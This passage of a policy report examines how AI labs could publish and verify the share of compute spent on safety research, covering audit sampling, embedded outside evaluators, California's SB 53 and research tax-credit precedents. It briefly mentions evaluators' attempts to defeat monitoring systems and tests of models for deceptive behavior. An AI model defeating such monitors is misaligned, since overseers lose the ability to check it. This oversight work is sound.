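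For proportional allocation, assessors should compare their percentages project by project, because large disagreements about individual projects can cancel out in the total. If a second assessor counted 30% of preference training as safety instead of 20%, and 30% of supervision methods instead of 50%, the lab's safety share would still be 17.8%.

### Dean and Larsen's procedure

Dean and Larsen describe how a lab could produce a compute figure that an outsider can check. The lab starts by logging all of its computing work in chip-hours and classifying each entry as R&D, serving customers, running models internally, or monitoring. An R&D entry records the type of chip, the time window, and the code and datasets used, in addition to the owner and the links between jobs and agents mentioned earlier. A customer-use entry also records whether the results feed into training, and a monitoring entry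 links to the work being monitored.

The log has no separate field for a job's purpose. Dean and Larsen don't need one, because they classify work by its effect on capability. A lab using the primary-purpose rule would have to add the purpose, preferably by linking each job to an approved project.

Next, the lab converts hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion ratio can change safety's share of the compute. Suppose safety teams use 100 hours on H100s while capability teams use 100 hours on a newer chip. If the lab counts each new chip as two H100s, safety's share is 33%. If it counts each as three, the share is 25%. Either ratio might be defensible, since a chip can be twice as fast at one task and three times as fast at another. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish their ratios.

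AI systems and people then classify the work as capability or non-capability, and the lab estimates how much compute was idle. Idle compute includes spare chips, chips out of service and new equipment not yet in use.

The lab publishes the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks. It also explains its method, lists possible mistakes and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimates its error rate. Finally, it describes a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. A project that used twice as much compute as another is twice as likely to be in the sample.

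A sample of thirty projects would be enough to catch large errors but not small ones. If the lab had misclassified 10% of its non-capability compute, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one misclassified project. If it had misclassified 1%, the chance would be only 26%. These figures assume that each draw is independent and that a reader can recognize a misclassified project from its description. A lab could write descriptions that make such projects look harmless, but an auditor with access to the code and datasets would be harder to mislead.

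The sample also includes only projects that the lab has called non-capability, so it can reveal capability work among them but not safety work that the lab has called capability. The first error is the one that matters for a limit on capability research. To check a safety share, an auditor would need to sample both groups.

In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. The auditor could trace sampled jobs to the people who ran them and independently reclassify some of the work. Recalculating the share after merging or splitting a few projects would also help, since redrawing project boundaries can change the result.

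### How large the error could be

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because a lab ordered to slow down would have strong reasons to get around the check. Even with better reporting channels, executives could lie, or staff could conspire without their knowledge. Labs could also leave out compute from outside the company or misclassify capability work. Dean and Larsen recommend that labs explicitly state in their reports that they have done neither. They also expect a reporting requirement to encourage internal checks, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure their statements were true.

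They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure, though this is their estimate, not the result of a trial. How useful that limit would be depends on whether it means six percentage points or 6% of each reported figure. In their illustration of a slowdown, capability R&D falls from about two-thirds of all compute to about a fifth, and an error of six percentage points would not hide such a fall. But the illustration begins with only 4% of compute in non-capability R&D, so with the same error the true figure could be anything from zero to 10%. If the error were 6% of each reported figure, the 4% would be accurate to within about a quarter of a percentage point.

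A voluntary figure like Anthropic's puts a lab under less pressure than a legal limit would, so the basic version might be good enough for now. It would give readers much more to examine than a percentage without a list of projects.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees'. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify that a lab follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. A promised safety share would be one such commitment. Anthropic also wants outside validation of at least some of the measurements it published that month. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that the company thinks other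 labs could reproduce its measure of AI-led research with their own data and third-party validation.

Anthropic has since given six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. The six employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without seeing the architecture, they could find it hard to judge whether a safety experiment also improves a model. The other limits should matter less for checking how the lab divides its research.

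Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and to find problems only in the areas they have time to reach. His objection is strong for a general audit but weaker for a safety share, because a small team can check a random sample of projects without reading the rest. The team would need to choose the sample itself, from a complete list of projects.

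METR has shown that outsiders can estimate a disputed quantity from a lab's internal records. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR interviewed employees and analyzed internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

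None of this requires an evaluator to check a safety share. By early November 2026, METR had listed reviews of labs' risk reports, tests of new models and attempts to defeat monitoring systems, but no review of how a lab divides its research. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 proposal that draws on industries with established auditing, would also focus on risk, in four categories, according to its summary.

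OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

One of Apollo's conditions would make a primary-purpose audit difficult. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a "safety" project was really meant to improve a product, the auditor might have to find a document that proved it before publishing the claim. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

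Amodei now wants legislation to make embedded evaluators mandatory, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A law could also require evaluators to examine research records. It could change who chooses the evaluators too, since labs currently pick their own.

### California's SB 53 and securities filings

Dean and Larsen suggest that labs start by adding their compute disclosures to the documents that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) already requires. The law requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, as quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The framework must explain how the company identifies and manages catastrophic risks, but it does not have to cover the company's research effort, so a lab can comply without counting its safety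 projects. METR also lists nine elements common to 12 companies' safety policies, such as capability thresholds and model security, and none of them is the share of research devoted to safety.

A lab could still commit in its framework to publishing a safety share. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a large developer carries out its framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and this exemption would probably protect a lab that made a defensible choice about an ambiguous project. The penalty would therefore deter false records more than it would deter generous classification.

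A lab could also satisfy the law with a document that has little influence on its decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy.

Materially false statements in securities filings carry stronger penalties, because investors can sue over them and regulators can bring their own cases. But US accounting rules require companies to disclose only their total R&D expense, not how much of it was for safety. A newer rule, for financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, will make public companies break down their expenses by type, such as employee pay and depreciation. This could help an auditor check the total cost of staff and chips, but not the purpose of the work.

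A listed lab that chose to put its safety share in an annual report would take on legal risk, but the figure would not necessarily be audited. The accountants who audit a company's financial statements do not normally verify figures elsewhere in the report, so the lab would have to hire someone to check the share, or regulators would have to require a check. It would generally be easier to hold the lab legally responsible for a share it reported for a past year than for one it promised, since US law gives companies some protection for forward-looking statements that come with suitable warnings.

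### A precedent in research tax credits

For decades, tax authorities have checked companies' claims about the purpose of their research. A company can claim the US research credit only if the work meets several tests. One requires at least 80% of the research activities to be part of a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality. Work on style or appearance does not qualify. To check a claim, tax officials can examine project records, interview engineers and demand evidence of how staff spent their time.

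The rules also deal with project boundaries. If a whole product fails the tests, the company can apply them to its largest component, then to smaller parts until one qualifies. This "shrink-back" rule lets a company claim for a new engine in an otherwise ordinary vehicle. An AI lab could use the same approach to count a safety filter without counting the whole training run that contains it.

A company with poor records can lose research tax credits. In *Little Sandy Coal v. Commissioner* (2023), a US appeals court upheld the denial of a shipbuilder's credits because the company had not shown that enough of its employees' activities were experimentation. The company had relied partly on how much of the ships' design was new, but that could not establish what the employees had done. Similarly, a lab could not prove that 20% of its preference training was for safety by showing that safety accounted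 for 20% of the finished model's good behavior.

Random checks can reveal much more misreporting than expected. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, first estimated that error and fraud made up under 4% of the cost of research tax relief in 2020–21, but raised the estimate to about 17% after examining a random sample of claims. The problem was mostly in the scheme for smaller companies. The rate was only about 4% in the scheme used mainly by large companies, so frontier labs may report more accurately than the overall figure suggests.

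Tax officials have advantages that an AI auditor lacks, including legal powers to demand records and penalties for false claims. They also have an easier question to answer, because a project that makes a product both safer and more capable can qualify as experimentation without anyone separating the two aims. The precedent supports checking purpose through records and random samples, but it gives less reason to expect agreement about dual-purpose work.

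### The case against disclosure

Labs can object that all this would be expensive. Keeping a chip log may cost little, since scheduling software already records most of the data, but linking each job to a project and reviewing doubtful cases takes skilled staff, some of whom might otherwise be doing safety research. A lab could reduce the cost by publishing quarterly and checking only a sample of its classifications. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues include more visibility into automated AI R&D among measures they think would have low costs, or clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be small. That supports starting with a simple disclosure, but not necessarily paying for the most detailed one.

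Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A single percentage reveals little about how a lab trains its models, but a fortnightly breakdown could show competitors when a large training run began. Project descriptions could reveal more. A lab can delay publication and show sensitive details only to the auditor. The sample that Dean and Larsen want labs to describe would also come from projects with little capability benefit, so their descriptions should be the least useful to competitors. Descriptions of defenses against attackers might still need protection.

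Labs would face a different legal problem if they agreed with each other on how much capability research to do. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that regulators or private litigants could treat agreements to slow development as illegal limits on competition. A lab that publishes its own share without agreeing on a target with competitors should face much less of this risk.

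Publishing a number also gives a lab a reason to improve it by classifying projects generously or padding safety experiments. Random samples and separate reporting of tied work can limit generous classification. To catch padding, reviewers could ask what each sampled project produced, but they should not penalize a lab for failed projects, because useful research often fails.

This pressure would be greatest if a law or an executive's bonus depended on reaching a particular share. If the figure has no such consequences, the risk seems worth taking, because labs already make claims about their commitment to safety and outsiders have very few ways to check them.
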